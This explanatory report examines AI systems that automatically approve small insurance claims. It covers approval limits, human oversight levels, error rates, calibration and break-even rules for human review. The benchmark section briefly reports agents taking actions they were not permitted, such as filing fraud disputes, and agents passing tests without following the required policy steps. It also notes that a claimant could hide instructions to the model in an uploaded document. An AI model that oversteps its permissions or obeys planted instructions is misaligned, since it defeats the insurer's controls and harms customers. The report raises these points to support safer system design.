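# Automatic approval of small insurance claims by AI: limits, errors and human oversight

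## What it means to let an AI approve small claims

An insurance claim is a policyholder's request for money under a policy. For most of the history of insurance, an employee of the insurer had to approve each claim before it was paid. Some insurers no longer require this for small claims. Software reads the claim, checks it against the policy and sends the payment. Staff watch totals, alerts and samples, which insurers call monitoring, but do not approve individual claims. An automatic approval is a decision to pay that takes effect without a person agreeing to that claim, and the approval limit is the largest claim the software may approve alone.

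Small claims suit automatic approval because they are numerous and mostly similar, and the staff time to review one can cost a good part of the claim's value. However, some wrong payments go out without anyone reviewing them. Whether automatic approval is sensible depends mostly on how many of these there are and whether the insurer would notice an increase.

### One claim, handled twice

Suppose a tenant's $280 bicycle disappears from a locked shed. The tenant's policy covers theft after a $100 deductible (the part of any loss that the policyholder bears), so the insurer owes $180.

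In the older arrangement, the tenant phones the insurer or fills in a form, which insurers call the first notice of loss. The insurer opens a file and gives it to a claims handler, the employee who will decide the claim. The handler checks that the policy was in force on the day of the theft, that it covers theft from a shed and that no exclusion applies. The handler then checks the receipt and the police report and looks for signs of fraud, such as an earlier claim for the same bicycle. Finally, the handler calculates the payment of $180 and approves it, and the insurer pays the tenant.

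Most of the time it takes to process a small claim is spent waiting, and the wait is longest when the insurer is busiest. In Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, published in November 2025, a manager at the German insurer explained that a simple claim for spoiled food could take four days or more after a storm because the claims teams were concentrating on harder cases.

With automatic approval, the tenant files the claim in an app. At Lemonade, an American insurer that sells renters, home, pet and car policies mostly online, the tenant would chat with a claims bot named AI Jim, upload the receipt and perhaps a police report, record a video explaining the loss and enter bank details. The bot often pays or declines within seconds, according to Lemonade's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report that listed American companies file with the securities regulator. Allianz's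 *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (March 2026) describes a similar process for pet insurance in Germany. The customer uploads an invoice, character-recognition software turns the image into text, and AI models check fields such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy data. If the system is uncertain, it passes the case to a person. Passing a claim to a person for any reason is called a referral.

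The checks on the bicycle are much the same in both versions. But the handler in the first version worked out what the policy owed and also committed the insurer to pay it, and no employee makes that commitment in the second.

### Authority to settle

Insurers set approval limits for staff long before they used AI. They commonly give each claims handler a settlement authority, which is the largest amount that person may settle a claim for without asking anyone. A new handler's authority is small, a supervisor's is larger, and the biggest claims go to a manager or a committee. A handler can still do all the work on a claim above their limit, but someone more senior has to sign it off. The limit caps what one person's mistake can cost, and the insurer can raise it as that person builds up a record.

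An approval limit gives software the same kind of authority, and Lemonade uses the same vocabulary. AI Jim sends human experts the claims "he is not authorized to settle", along with those where it identifies concerns. A claim can therefore be referred because it is too large or because it is doubtful. The $180 bicycle claim is far below a $500 limit, but it should still go to a person if the police report gives a different date from the video.

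A limit on the size of each claim restricts a human handler's total payouts more than it restricts software's. A handler with $500 of authority who decides 40 claims a day can commit at most $20,000 that day, so handlers have rarely needed a separate limit on their total. Different handlers will also make different mistakes. Software isn't limited by working hours, and it applies the same models and rules to every claim, so one defect, such as misreading the decimal point on a common invoice template, can make it decide thousands of claims wrongly in the same way. A per-claim limit doesn't prevent this. An insurer that wants to cap the damage also needs to limit the total the system may pay out in a day or other period.

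### Four levels of human involvement

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now in version 1.5, as guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents. These agents are software that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal. The framework distinguishes four levels of human involvement, which help to classify the automatic approval of small claims and are easiest to follow using the bicycle claim as an example.

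At the level IMDA calls "agent proposes, human operates", a person reviews and approves every action. The software could draft the coverage finding and the calculation, and a handler would confirm each. At the "agent and human collaborate" level, the software needs approval only for significant steps. IMDA gives making a payment as an example of such a step, so a person would still have to approve the $180. The person can also pause the software or take over at any time.

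Under "agent operates, human approves", a person must approve only critical steps and failures. IMDA's example is a payment above a predefined amount, which is in effect an approval limit. Finally, under "agent operates, human observes", nobody approves anything while the software completes its task, though people may audit its actions afterwards. In claims work, an audit means deciding a sample of approved claims afresh to measure errors, whereas a review means a person checks a claim before the insurer pays it.

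Automatic approval below a limit falls between the last two levels, and the right label depends on which claims are being described. For the claims department as a whole it is "human approves", since anything above $500 needs a person's approval. For the bicycle claim it is "human observes". An insurer can therefore say accurately that humans remain involved in its system even if no person was involved in a particular claim.

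IMDA also distinguishes an agent's autonomy, or how far it decides how to act, from its action-space, the actions it can take, including the transactions it can execute. An approval limit works best as a restriction on the action-space. Payment software that rejects any automatic payment above $500 enforces the limit whatever the AI model concludes about the claim, whereas a limit written only in the model's instructions depends on the model following them. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, IMDA recommends system-level controls for human approval where possible, because instructions to a model can fail or be bypassed.

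Dayos, a Singapore-based automation firm described in the framework, already works at the "observes" level for most of its cases, though these are internal IT tickets, not insurance claims. An agent handles 60% of the tickets, such as password resets, with no engineer involved, and a designated reviewer audits a cross-section biweekly. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before the agent acts. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

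Dayos can rely on audits after the fact for two reasons, and neither applies well to insurance. First, every action in its automated tier is reversible, whereas an insurer that overpays a claimant by $150 will often spend more trying to recover the money than it gets back. Second, the employee who asked for a password reset confirms that it worked or reports that it didn't. Claimants who are paid less than the policy owes have every reason to complain, so complaints will reveal some underpayments. Overpayments, including payments on claims that were owed nothing, usually go unnoticed until someone checks, because the claimants have almost no reason to report them.

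### What Lemonade and Allianz report

Lemonade reports that at the end of 2025, its AI Jim system took the first notice of loss without human help 96% of the time, and the company automated roughly 55% of its claims from start to finish.

That 55% is a share of claims. The share of the money is probably lower, since simple claims are the most likely to go through automatically. The figure also includes both claims the bot pays and claims it declines, and Lemonade does not separate the two, so it can't be used as a rate of automatic approval. The company adds that it pays a meaningful portion of simple theft and standard pet claims almost instantly, but that in many cases a person also reviews the incident before approval.

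Rates of instant claims have since risen in pet and renters insurance, according to Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q2 2026* (2026), which doesn't give the figures. Lemonade reports that the cost of handling claims fell to 5% of premiums from 13% in the third quarter of 2022, and it puts the industry average at about 9%. In pet insurance, it reports that the cost of handling a claim fell from $65 to $14.

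These savings are large, but they are only in handling costs, which would also be very low at an insurer that approved every claim. Overpayments would raise the loss ratio, the share of premiums spent on claims and on handling them. Lemonade's gross loss ratio fell from 67% to 60% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, which is weak evidence against widespread overpayment. Prices, weather and the mix of policies also affect the ratio, so steady overpayments of two or three per cent of the money could easily go unnoticed.

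Allianz's pet business in Germany is the closest of these deployments to the "observes" level. Allianz reports that it processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025 and paid simple claims a few hours after filing. Its *The Top 10 Questions and Answers*, also from March 2026, adds that staff carry out regular sample checks and that a person takes over whenever a customer complains. The sample checks sound like an audit, but Allianz does not explain how many claims staff look at or whether they decide each one afresh.

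### Who approves the payment in Australia?

Allianz's other well-known system, Project Nemo, is harder to classify. It launched in Australia in July 2025 and handles claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's November 2025 account describes an imaginary customer in Adelaide who claims 250 Australian dollars after a 20-hour outage. Seven AI agents process the claim. A planner starts the work, and a cyber agent oversees data security. A coverage agent checks the policy, a weather agent looks for a storm that matches the claim, a fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, and a payout agent sets the amount. The seventh, which Allianz calls the audit agent although it acts before any payment, writes a summary for an employee, who makes the payment decision. The process takes less than five minutes from filing to the final human review.

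On this account, the AI approves no claims automatically. Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services, said, "By design, payout decisions are never automated." *AI trial provides blueprint for future, Allianz says*, an article in the Australian trade press, calls the project a pilot and also reports that a human makes the final payout decision, but it relies on Allianz's own statements and so confirms little.

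By March 2026, Allianz's emphasis had changed. It wrote that human oversight "remains decisive", citing as evidence that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, but it did not describe a human making the final decision on every payment. One natural reading is that approvals now go through without human review, since there would be little reason to single out rejections if an employee still decided each claim. Yet the same passage mentions training staff to challenge AI "recommendations", and dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes. These can differ only if someone can still overrule the system, at least some of the time.

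It is unclear whether an employee still authorises every food-spoilage payment in Australia. Allianz's general statements do not settle this, because the company uses "human-in-the-loop" in two senses. In November it meant that professionals always review and confirm outcomes. In March it meant that designated people monitor the AI's use and can intervene. Allianz also calls employees "the final decisionmakers" on the same page that describes automatic payout of German pet claims, so that phrase evidently does not imply that a person approves each payment. The strongest evidence is the November statement, which Allianz did not retract in March.

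Even the 500 Australian dollars cited in every account of the project may not be an approval limit. In November Allianz called it a threshold for these claims, but in March it said that customers request no more than this amount in 95% of cases. The March description gives the usual size of spoiled-food claims, not the amount the software may approve. Allianz names no limit for German pet claims in these accounts, and Lemonade names none in its description of AI Jim.

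The more serious gap is the missing error rate, the share of automatically approved claims that the insurer overpaid. Lemonade lists overpaying claims among the risks of its AI but gives no figure. Allianz has dashboards meant to detect deviations early but does not disclose what they have detected. Both companies may well know their error rates. Outsiders can learn from these documents how fast and cheap automatic claims handling is, but they cannot check how accurate it is.

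### The example insurer

Without published error rates, any worked example has to use made-up ones. The figures below are for an invented company, the example insurer, and are not estimates for Lemonade, Allianz or any other insurer.

| The example insurer | Figure |
|---|---|
| Approval limit | $500 |
| Claims approved automatically in a year | 120,000 |
| Average payment | $200 |
| Total paid on these claims | $24 million |
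| Error rate | 3%, or 3,600 claims |
| Average overpayment | $150 |
| Total overpaid | $540,000 |
| Dollar error rate | 2.25% |
| Cost of one review | $20 |
| Share of overpayments that a review catches | 60% |

The dollar error rate is the share of the money that was overpaid, here $540,000 out of $24 million, or 2.25%. It is lower than the 3% of claims with errors because the average overpayment ($150) is smaller than the average payment ($200). In a business where mistakes clustered among the largest claims, the dollar rate could be higher than the claim rate, with 3% of claims accounting for 5% of the money.

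The table does not include underpayments. The example insurer surely makes some, but they cost its customers money rather than the company. Subtracting them from the $540,000 would combine two kinds of mistake into one smaller figure.

The last row matters as much as the error rate because it describes the alternative, human review. A reviewer with a few minutes and the same photographs will also miss errors. If the example insurer had a person review all 120,000 claims before paying, it would catch 2,160 of the 3,600 overpayments and still make the other 1,440.

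## How the system decides a claim, and where it goes wrong

The example insurer's 3,600 overpayments may have different causes. Software completes about seven steps before the insurer pays a claim, and an error at any of them can lead to a wrong payment. The table shows the bicycle claim at each step.

| Step | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the documents and photographs | Receipt, police report, photographs, the tenant's account | Dates, amounts, names, a description of the loss | Takes the date of purchase for the date of the theft |
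| Match the policy | Name, policy number, date of loss | The policy in force that day | Picks last year's policy, which had a lower deductible |
| Check cover | Policy wording, facts of the loss | Covered or not covered | Overlooks an exclusion, or applies one that doesn't fit |
| Check that the event happened | Police report, outside data | A finding on whether the theft took place as described | Accepts a police report about a different theft |
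| Score for fraud | Claim history, images, bank details | A score, such as 0.04 | Gives a low score to a fraud unlike any in past data |
| Calculate the amount | Value, deductible, policy limits, earlier payments | $180 | Forgets the deductible and arrives at $280 |
| Approve or refer | All of the above | A payment instruction or a referral | Approves despite conflicting dates |

The order of the steps varies between insurers, but every later step relies on the facts from the first one. If the software misreads the date of the theft, it may match the claim to last year's policy, apply last year's deductible and calculate the wrong payment, even if it makes no other error.

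Checking cover takes more judgement than the table suggests. According to *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities of how language models handle insurance claims, an exclusion blocks payment only if the circumstances it describes are present, they are connected to the loss, the exclusion is legally valid and no exception restores the cover. Suppose the policy excludes theft from unlocked buildings and the tenant had left the shed unlocked, but the thief cut through the back wall. The unlocked door had nothing to do with the theft, so by this reasoning the insurer still owes the $180. Software that only checks whether the door was locked would wrongly refuse the claim.

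To check that the event happened, an insurer needs evidence from someone other than the claimant. For spoiled food, Allianz's weather agent can compare the claim with storm records. Evidence for a stolen bicycle is rarely as good, since the police report mostly records what the tenant told the police. Forged evidence, covered in a later section, makes this step harder still.

The calculation can also have several stages. *InsClaimBench* works through a medical claim for 24,000 yuan, of which 2,000 is outside the policy's scope and another source has already paid 10,000. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, so on the remaining 12,000 the insurer owes 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 yuan. A system that missed the earlier payment would start from 22,000 and arrive at 17,000, which is 10,000 yuan too much. The policy's overall limit must also be applied, so if only 6,500 remains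 under it, the insurer owes 6,500 instead of 7,000.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

Insurers can automate these steps with three kinds of software, and most systems will mix them.

Fixed rules are instructions that a programmer writes, such as "subtract the deductible" or "refer the claim if the policy had lapsed". They always give the same answer for the same facts and are easy to test. They fail when the facts are wrong or when nobody foresaw the situation.

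A classifier learns from past claims how to sort new ones, and usually outputs a probability. Fraud scores typically work this way. A classifier can pick up patterns that nobody would have written as a rule, but it also learns the mistakes in the old decisions, and its scores become less reliable when new claims stop resembling old ones.

A language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can extract the date from a rambling account of a theft. A language-model agent can also look up the policy, use a calculator and choose what to do next. Its typical errors are harder to anticipate. It may state a date that isn't in any document, skip a check or give a different answer when run again.

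Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* that rule engines and language models complement each other. A rule engine works well when the logic is known and the relevant facts are available, while a language model helps when the facts are in messy text. Their experiment tested decisions about whether to sell insurance to small businesses, not whether to pay claims. They compared a single language model, a model that could retrieve passages from the underwriting guidebook, and a system of several agents that also checked outside data and applied rules in explicit steps. The multi-agent system did best. Its largest gains were on applications that needed several steps of reasoning or lacked information, where it was less likely to make a decision the evidence didn't support. However, the applications were synthetic,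 and the researchers warn that each extra agent makes a system harder to audit.

For the bicycle claim, this suggests using a language model to read the police report and ordinary code to subtract the $100, since there is little reason to use a model for arithmetic that code does perfectly.

### Five kinds of wrong payment

The steps describe where an error begins. For the accounts, the kind of wrong payment matters more, and there are five.

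The insurer may pay a claim on which it owed nothing, for example because the tenant's policy had lapsed, so the whole $180 is an overpayment. The insurer may also owe something but pay too much, as when the software fails to subtract the $100 deductible and pays $280 instead of $180. Or it may pay twice because the tenant filed once in the app and again by phone, and the system opened two claims. Each claim looks correct on its own, so the insurer can find the duplicate only by comparing them.

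The fourth kind is payment to the wrong person. If the software misreads a digit of the bank account number, the insurer pays $180 to a stranger and still owes the tenant $180. The amount on the file is right, so checking the calculation would not reveal the error.

Finally, the insurer may underpay. If the software deducts $60 for wear although the policy promises the full replacement price, the tenant receives $120. A wrongful refusal is an underpayment of the entire amount. The example insurer's error rate counts only overpayments, so a software change that reduced overpayments by underpaying more customers would look like an improvement.

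### How small error rates add up

Suppose each of the seven steps is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and no later step catches an earlier mistake. The chance of processing a claim without error is then 0.99⁷, or 93.2%, so about one claim in fifteen would contain a mistake. At 95% per step, only about 70% of claims would be fully correct. To reach 97% overall, each step would have to be right about 99.6% of the time.

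Assuming that errors at different steps are independent can make the estimate only slightly too optimistic. If seven steps are each 99% accurate and their errors never fall on the same claim, 93% of claims will be fully correct, almost the same as under independence. If the errors all fall on the same claims, the figure rises to 99%. Real systems lie somewhere between, because a blurred receipt can cause errors at several steps.

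Only some of the 6.8% of claims with a mistake would be overpaid. Other mistakes don't change the payment, reduce it, or make the claim look odd enough for the system to refer it. A system with these step accuracies could therefore have the example insurer's 3% error rate. But the insurer can't work out one figure from the other, so it needs to check the finished payments as well as each step.

### The two gates before payment

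Once the software has an amount, it checks the claim against both an approval limit and a confidence threshold. The system gives its decision a confidence score, meant to be the probability that the decision is right, and refers any claim that scores below the threshold. With a threshold of 95%, it would pay the bicycle claim at a confidence of 97% and refer it at 80%. It would refer a $2,000 claim even at 99%, because the amount is over the approval limit.

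The first gate only compares two numbers. The second also depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence scores match how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 95% of the claims to which it gives 95% confidence. If it is right less often, it is overconfident.

Suppose 1,000 claims fall below the limit. The model correctly decides 98% of the 900 straightforward claims but only 70% of the 100 messy ones. A well-calibrated model would report 98% confidence for the first group and 70% for the second. With a threshold of 95%, the system pays the 900 and refers the 100, so 18 wrong decisions get through. An overconfident model that is just as accurate, but worse at identifying its errors, might report 99% and 96% confidence for the two groups. All 1,000 claims would then pass the threshold, and 48 wrong decisions would get through.

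In this case the insurer could fix the problem by raising the approval threshold to 97%, because the model still gives the messy claims lower scores. If the model gave both groups 99%, no threshold would separate them. An insurer therefore needs to check whether the scores rank claims correctly, as well as whether they are accurate on average. It needs to check both for each type of claim, because a model that is well calibrated overall can still be badly overconfident about one type, such as water damage.

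The effect at the example insurer could be large. Suppose it approves only claims with confidence of at least 99%. If the scores were well calibrated, no more than about 1,200 of its 120,000 approvals would be wrong. It makes 3,600 overpayments, at least 2,400 more than the scores imply. At $150 each, those 2,400 overpayments cost $360,000 a year.

It is hard to get a trustworthy confidence score from a language model. An insurer can ask the model for a percentage, but that number is just more generated text. It can also run the claim several times and count how often the answers agree, but this measures consistency, and a model that misreads an invoice the same way each time will still get a high score. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), a report on a prototype for processing claims documents, lists as an open research question when confidence scores should trigger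 human oversight. Until an insurer has compared the scores with the correct decisions on a sample of its own claims, it has little basis for choosing a threshold of 95% over 90% or 99%.

### Experiments on insurance claims

In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model, training an existing model further on about 2 million real vehicle warranty claims. The model had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and ran on the company's own computers. It received the customer's complaint and the mechanic's account of the cause, then proposed a repair. Human graders compared its answer with the repair the technician had recorded and scored it from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.8 counted as correct.

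The fine-tuned model was right on 81.5% of 200 claims that people had verified, with an uncertainty of about five percentage points either way for a sample of this size. On the subset with clear and consistent records, it was right 92% of the time. The general-purpose models in the main comparison scored between 56% and 64%, even though Mo and colleagues counted only the usable answers from those models.

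The gap between 81.5% and 92% suggests that some apparent errors come from poor records. The test also counts a prediction as correct if it matches a garage's needless replacement of a part. In a separate check of 1,500 claims, another language model did the grading and scored only 81 (5.4%) below 0.8, whereas the human graders had marked 18.5% of their sample as wrong. The samples differ, but an insurer that used a model to grade its claims system would want to know whether that grader was as strict as its staff.

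More importantly, predicting a repair is only one part of deciding a claim. The model did not check whether the warranty covered the part, look for fraud or set the payment. Mo and colleagues designed it to speed up the work of claim adjusters. Their result supports using a narrowly trained model for one step and leaving the decision to someone else.

*InsClaimBench* covers much more of the process. It contains 3,780 invented claims in motor, property and health insurance. A language model wrote the claim files, and rules set by claims experts determined the correct answers. Six models judged whether each rule was met, then whether the claim was payable, then how much the insurer owed.

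OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model on individual rules, got 95.5% of them right but got every rule right in only 36.9% of claims. The average claim involves about 23 rules, so 95.5% accuracy on each would leave about 35% of claims free of errors if the errors were independent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 87.1% of rules right, which by the same calculation would leave only about 4% of claims free of errors, yet it got every rule right in 26.5% of them. Its errors clustered heavily, and it misjudged one property rule in 77% of cases. A later section considers repeated errors of this kind.

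An error on one rule often made no difference to the outcome. Depending on the model, 48% to 67% of all claims had a correct final decision despite an error on at least one rule. Even so, the models decided correctly whether to pay in only 74% to 80% of claims, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. Kimi-K2.6 had the best score on whether to pay, at 80.2%, but it fell to 64.3% and lost first place when the amount also had to be correct.

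The models were least accurate, at 70% to 76%, when establishing what had happened and what caused it. *InsClaimBench* also pairs each claim with near-copies in which one changed fact reverses the outcome of a rule. Models got the new amount wrong in 9% to 19% of pairs even when they had correctly judged every changed rule and calculated the original amount.

Four claims experts who assessed roughly a tenth of the same material got the payment decision right 96.8% of the time and the amount right 96.3% of the time. The comparison favours the experts because they had the rules and the calculation method, while the models did not have the texts of the individual rules when deciding whether to pay. One of the experts' results is also hard to believe. They supposedly got 94% of individual rules right but every rule right in 92% of claims, so they would have had to get about four in five rules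 wrong in the few claims where they made any mistake.

The error rate on live claims could be higher or lower than these scores suggest. The test's claim files are synthetic and contain only text, so they leave out photographs and most of the contradictions and gaps in real documents, which would probably make live claims harder. But the models had to decide every claim, whereas a live system could refer the doubtful ones, and many claims below $500 are simpler than those in the test. *InsClaimBench* reports no confidence scores, so it can't show whether a second gate would have stopped the errors. Its accuracy scores also count wrongful payments and wrongful refusals as the same mistake, although only wrongful payments are overpayments.

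### Experiments on refund policies

The airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark from the customer-service AI company Sierra, also test whether a model pays according to a written policy. An agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a reservations database. In the second version, *τ²-Bench* (2025), a customer who complains about a cancelled flight may receive a certificate for $100 per passenger. Only silver and gold members, people with travel insurance and business-class passengers qualify. The agent must confirm the facts first and must not offer compensation unless the customer asks. A qualifying family of four could receive $400, about the size of a small insurance claim.

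In 2025, models did poorly on this kind of task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on 50 airline tasks with the same supporting software. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 56%, and GPT-5 completed 30%. By 2026, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, leading models routinely scored above 80% on the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

Part of that rise may come from changes in the test. Sierra has corrected many of the original tasks, so older and newer scores may not be comparable. Test examples have also leaked. The leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* reports that its maintainers removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's demonstration file contained examples from the test.

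The scoring also lets an agent pass without following the policy, which matters more for insurers. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, an agent succeeds if the database ends in the correct state and the customer has heard the required facts. A language model also judges whether the agent complied with the policy, but this doesn't affect the score, much as in the original benchmark. An agent that skipped a required confirmation would pass if it happened to reach the right result. In claims work, the same agent might skip confirming a loss and pay for one that never happened.

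Sometimes the error is in the written policy. *PolicyBank* (2026) identifies three places where the airline policy's text differs from what its writers intended. Under one sentence, customers get $50 per passenger for a delay only if they also want to change or cancel the booking. The writers meant to compensate eligible customers whether or not they kept the booking. A model that follows the text exactly will underpay some of them. An insurer's claims manual probably contains similar sentences, which experienced handlers have learned to read as the company meant them.

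Sierra's newer banking test is harder. The agent has to search 698 documents, and a typical task draws on about 19 of them and takes nine or ten actions. At the test's launch in March 2026, the best model completed 25.5% of tasks on the first try. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%, and it completed 20.6% of tasks on all four attempts. If every task were equally difficult, a model with a 37.4% success rate would succeed on all four attempts only about 2% of the time. The model evidently handles some tasks dependably and others hardly at all, which is encouraging for an insurer that can tell in advance which claims it will handle dependably.

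At launch, even when Sierra gave the agents the relevant documents so that they did not have to search, the best result was only about 40%. Sierra also found that many models completed the expected actions and then took others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a card replacement.

Most small claims need far fewer documents than this, so the 37.4% figure is too pessimistic for them, and models released since GPT-5.5 may do better. The tests also leave out real customers, photographs and receipts, and they count a task as failed whether the mistake is worth $5 or $500. They are more useful as evidence of how models handle written instructions, which an insurer should consider when setting its approval limit.

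### Keeping the limit outside the model

A $500 limit written only in the prompt, the instructions a language model receives with each claim, fails whenever the model doesn't follow it. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an airline task that Claude 4 Sonnet failed even though its written policy included an instruction to deny requests that broke the policy.

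Mo and colleagues measured how often models followed a simpler instruction, to answer in a fixed format that other software could read. One model complied 6.5% of the time and another 86.5%. These were small models, and current ones follow such instructions much better. Fine-tuning raised compliance to 100% on the 200 test claims, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At the example insurer, that would mean up to 1,800 failures a year among 120,000 claims. Only some of these failures would involve payments above the limit, but those would be the largest payments. A claimant might also hide an instruction to the model in an uploaded document.

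The insurer enforces the limit in ordinary software. The model has no access to the bank account and can only send a request with the claim number, amount and payee to a separate payment service. The service adds the amount to any earlier payments on that claim and refers the request to a person if the total exceeds $500. Without this step, two $450 payments on the same claim could each pass the check. The service takes the limit from a setting that the model cannot change, and if a check fails to run, it refers the claim to a person instead of paying it.

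The same service can catch other errors with simple checks. It can compare the bank account with the one on the policyholder's record, look for an earlier payment on the same invoice and track payments against the total limit. These checks would stop many duplicates and payments to the wrong person. They wouldn't stop the system from paying $180 on a lapsed policy or $280 where the insurer owed $180, since both amounts are below the limit and would go to the right customer.

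The payment service should also enforce the confidence threshold, though this protects less than the approval limit does. The service can refuse every claim with a score below 95%, but the score comes from the model or from software that interprets the model's answers. An overconfident system will send wrongly approved $180 claims with scores of 99%, and the service will pay them. The approval limit still caps the loss from each mistake at $500.

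## How the approval limit is chosen

The insurer has to choose the limit, since the payment service can enforce $500 or $5,000 equally well. A higher limit saves the cost of some reviews but lets through overpayments that reviewers would have caught. If only money is considered, the right limit is the claim size at which a review costs as much as the overpayment it would prevent on average.

### The break-even rule

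Suppose the software proposes to pay a claim of x dollars, and the insurer is deciding whether a person should check it first. Let p be the chance that the payment is too high, s the share of the payment that the policy did not owe when this happens, and d the share of overpayments that reviewers catch. On average, a review then saves the insurer p × s × d × x. If a review costs c, it pays for itself when

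p × s × d × x > c

The break-even claim is therefore c ÷ (p × s × d). Below that size, the insurer does better to approve the claim automatically.

For the example insurer, p is 3%, d is 60% and c is $20. The average overpayment is $150 and the average payment $200, so s is 75%. A review then saves 1.35 cents per dollar of the claim, so the saving covers the $20 cost once the claim reaches about $1,480. If p rises to 10%, the saving is 4.5 cents per dollar and the break-even claim falls to about $444.

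Most small claims fall far below this. Reviewing a $200 claim prevents $2.70 of overpayment on average. Reviewing all 120,000 claims would cost $2.4 million a year and prevent at most $324,000 of overpayment, even if reviewers fully corrected every error they found.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, uses the same calculation to find the break-even cost of a review, at which automation is no better than reviewing everything. For the example insurer this is $2.70, or about four minutes of work if staff time costs $40 an hour. Few people could check a policy, a receipt and a police report in that time.

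### The error rate near the limit

Raising the limit from $500 to $600 affects only claims between those amounts, unless claimants change their behaviour. So p must be the error rate of claims near the limit. The average error rate for all automatic approvals can be badly misleading.

Suppose 6,000 of the example insurer's claims are for $450 to $500, and the system overpays 10% of them. If the error rate on the other 114,000 claims is 2.6%, the average is still 3%. Based on that average, the insurer would conclude that reviewing the 6,000 claims is a waste of money. But those reviews would cost $120,000 and prevent about $128,000 of overpayment, so the insurer should lower the limit to about $450. Reviewing a $500 claim breaks even when p is 8.9%, so if only 3% of claims around $500 are overpaid, the example insurer's limit is much too low by this rule.

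Deng's results show that an insurer shouldn't assume larger claims go wrong more often, though this is plausible because they tend to involve more items and offer more to a fraudster. Deng simulated automatic approval on three public sets of past transactions and compared the fraudulent share of the approved money with the fraudulent share of the approved transactions. The ratio of the first share to the second was 3.17 for European card payments, 1.21 for online purchases and 0.043 for Bitcoin transfers. The example insurer's ratio is 0.75. The card result is fragile because only a dozen or so frauds got through in a typical run, and a few large ones could account for it.

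The insurer should also estimate s from claims near the limit. If the usual mistake on a $500 payment is a missed $100 deductible, s is 20%, and the break-even claim is about $1,670 even when p is 10%.

An insurer considering raising its limit from $500 to $1,000 has no automatic approvals above $500 to learn from. It can instead run the software on larger claims that people have already reviewed and count how often the software would have overpaid. The reviewers' decisions are an imperfect standard for this test, because reviewers at the example insurer miss 40% of overpayments.

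### The cost of a review

The break-even claim is proportional to the review cost, c. It would be about $2,960 at $40 a review and about $740 at $10. Cheaper reviews are therefore a reason to lower the limit. If AI prepares the file well enough to halve the reviewer's time, the insurer should have people review more claims.

Insurers seldom publish what one review costs. The nearest public figure is in Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025*, where the average cost of handling a pet claim falls every year, from $44 in 2021 to $14 in 2025. That average includes claims that no person handled. If pet claims matched the company-wide automation rate of 55%, and automated claims cost nothing, the rest would average about $31 each. The average can also fall because people handle fewer claims, even if each one takes them as long as before. Lemonade's figures therefore make $20 a plausible cost for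 a review, but they aren't evidence that reviews have become cheaper.

The cost of a review, c, also depends on how busy the staff are. Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Books Q3 Net Loss of $37.5 Million* (2025) reports that Lemonade told shareholders it had turned claims handling from a variable expense into "a near fixed expense". If that is right, one more review costs almost nothing on a quiet day. After a storm, it delays other claims or requires another employee, so c is much higher and the rule supports temporarily raising the limit. That is an awkward time to loosen controls, because the insurer is already paying out faster than usual.

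### What the rule leaves out

Fast payment benefits both customers and insurers. Customers who get their money the same day don't phone to ask where it is, and they may be more likely to renew. If the example insurer values avoiding a delay at $5 a claim, a review effectively costs $25 and the break-even claim rises to about $1,850. However, a quick review need not delay payment by several days. Allianz reports that automation in Australia cut the processing time for food-spoilage claims under 500 Australian dollars from about seven days to less than one. Employees may still approve each of these payments, so the improvement may come mostly from shorter queues and better-prepared files.

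Reviewers' wrongful refusals make a larger difference. Suppose reviewers refuse 1% of the claims that the software had correctly decided to pay, and the insurer counts a dollar withheld from a customer as equal to a dollar overpaid. With p at 3%, the net benefit of a review drops from 1.35 cents per dollar to 0.38 cents, and the break-even claim rises from $1,480 to about $5,260. If reviewers wrongly refuse more than about 1.4% of these claims, review does more harm than good at every claim size. This calculation overstates the harm, since some customers will appeal and win. But an insurer can't know whether review is worthwhile if it has never measured its reviewers' mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, recommends measuring how often reviewers "correct" an output that was already right and how often they accept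 a wrong one.

The weight given to wrongful refusals is a choice, and fraud specialists often set it low. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) tested ways of dividing bank-account applications between software and fraud analysts. In their central scenario, rejecting an honest applicant counted 5.7% as much as accepting a fraudulent one, so about 17 wrongful rejections equalled one accepted fraud. The example insurer would need a good reason to use such a low weight, because a policyholder whose valid claim is refused loses money the insurer owed, while a rejected bank applicant can try another bank.

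The rule also treats p as fixed, although a higher limit may attract more fraud. Suppose the example insurer raises its limit to $1,000, which adds 10,000 claims averaging $750. Reviewing these claims cost $200,000 a year, and reviewers still missed $67,500 of overpayments, for a total of $267,500. If the error rate stays at 3% without reviews, automatic approval costs $168,750 in overpayments. If fraudsters notice the change and the rate doubles to 6%, it costs $337,500, which is more than the insurer lost with reviews.

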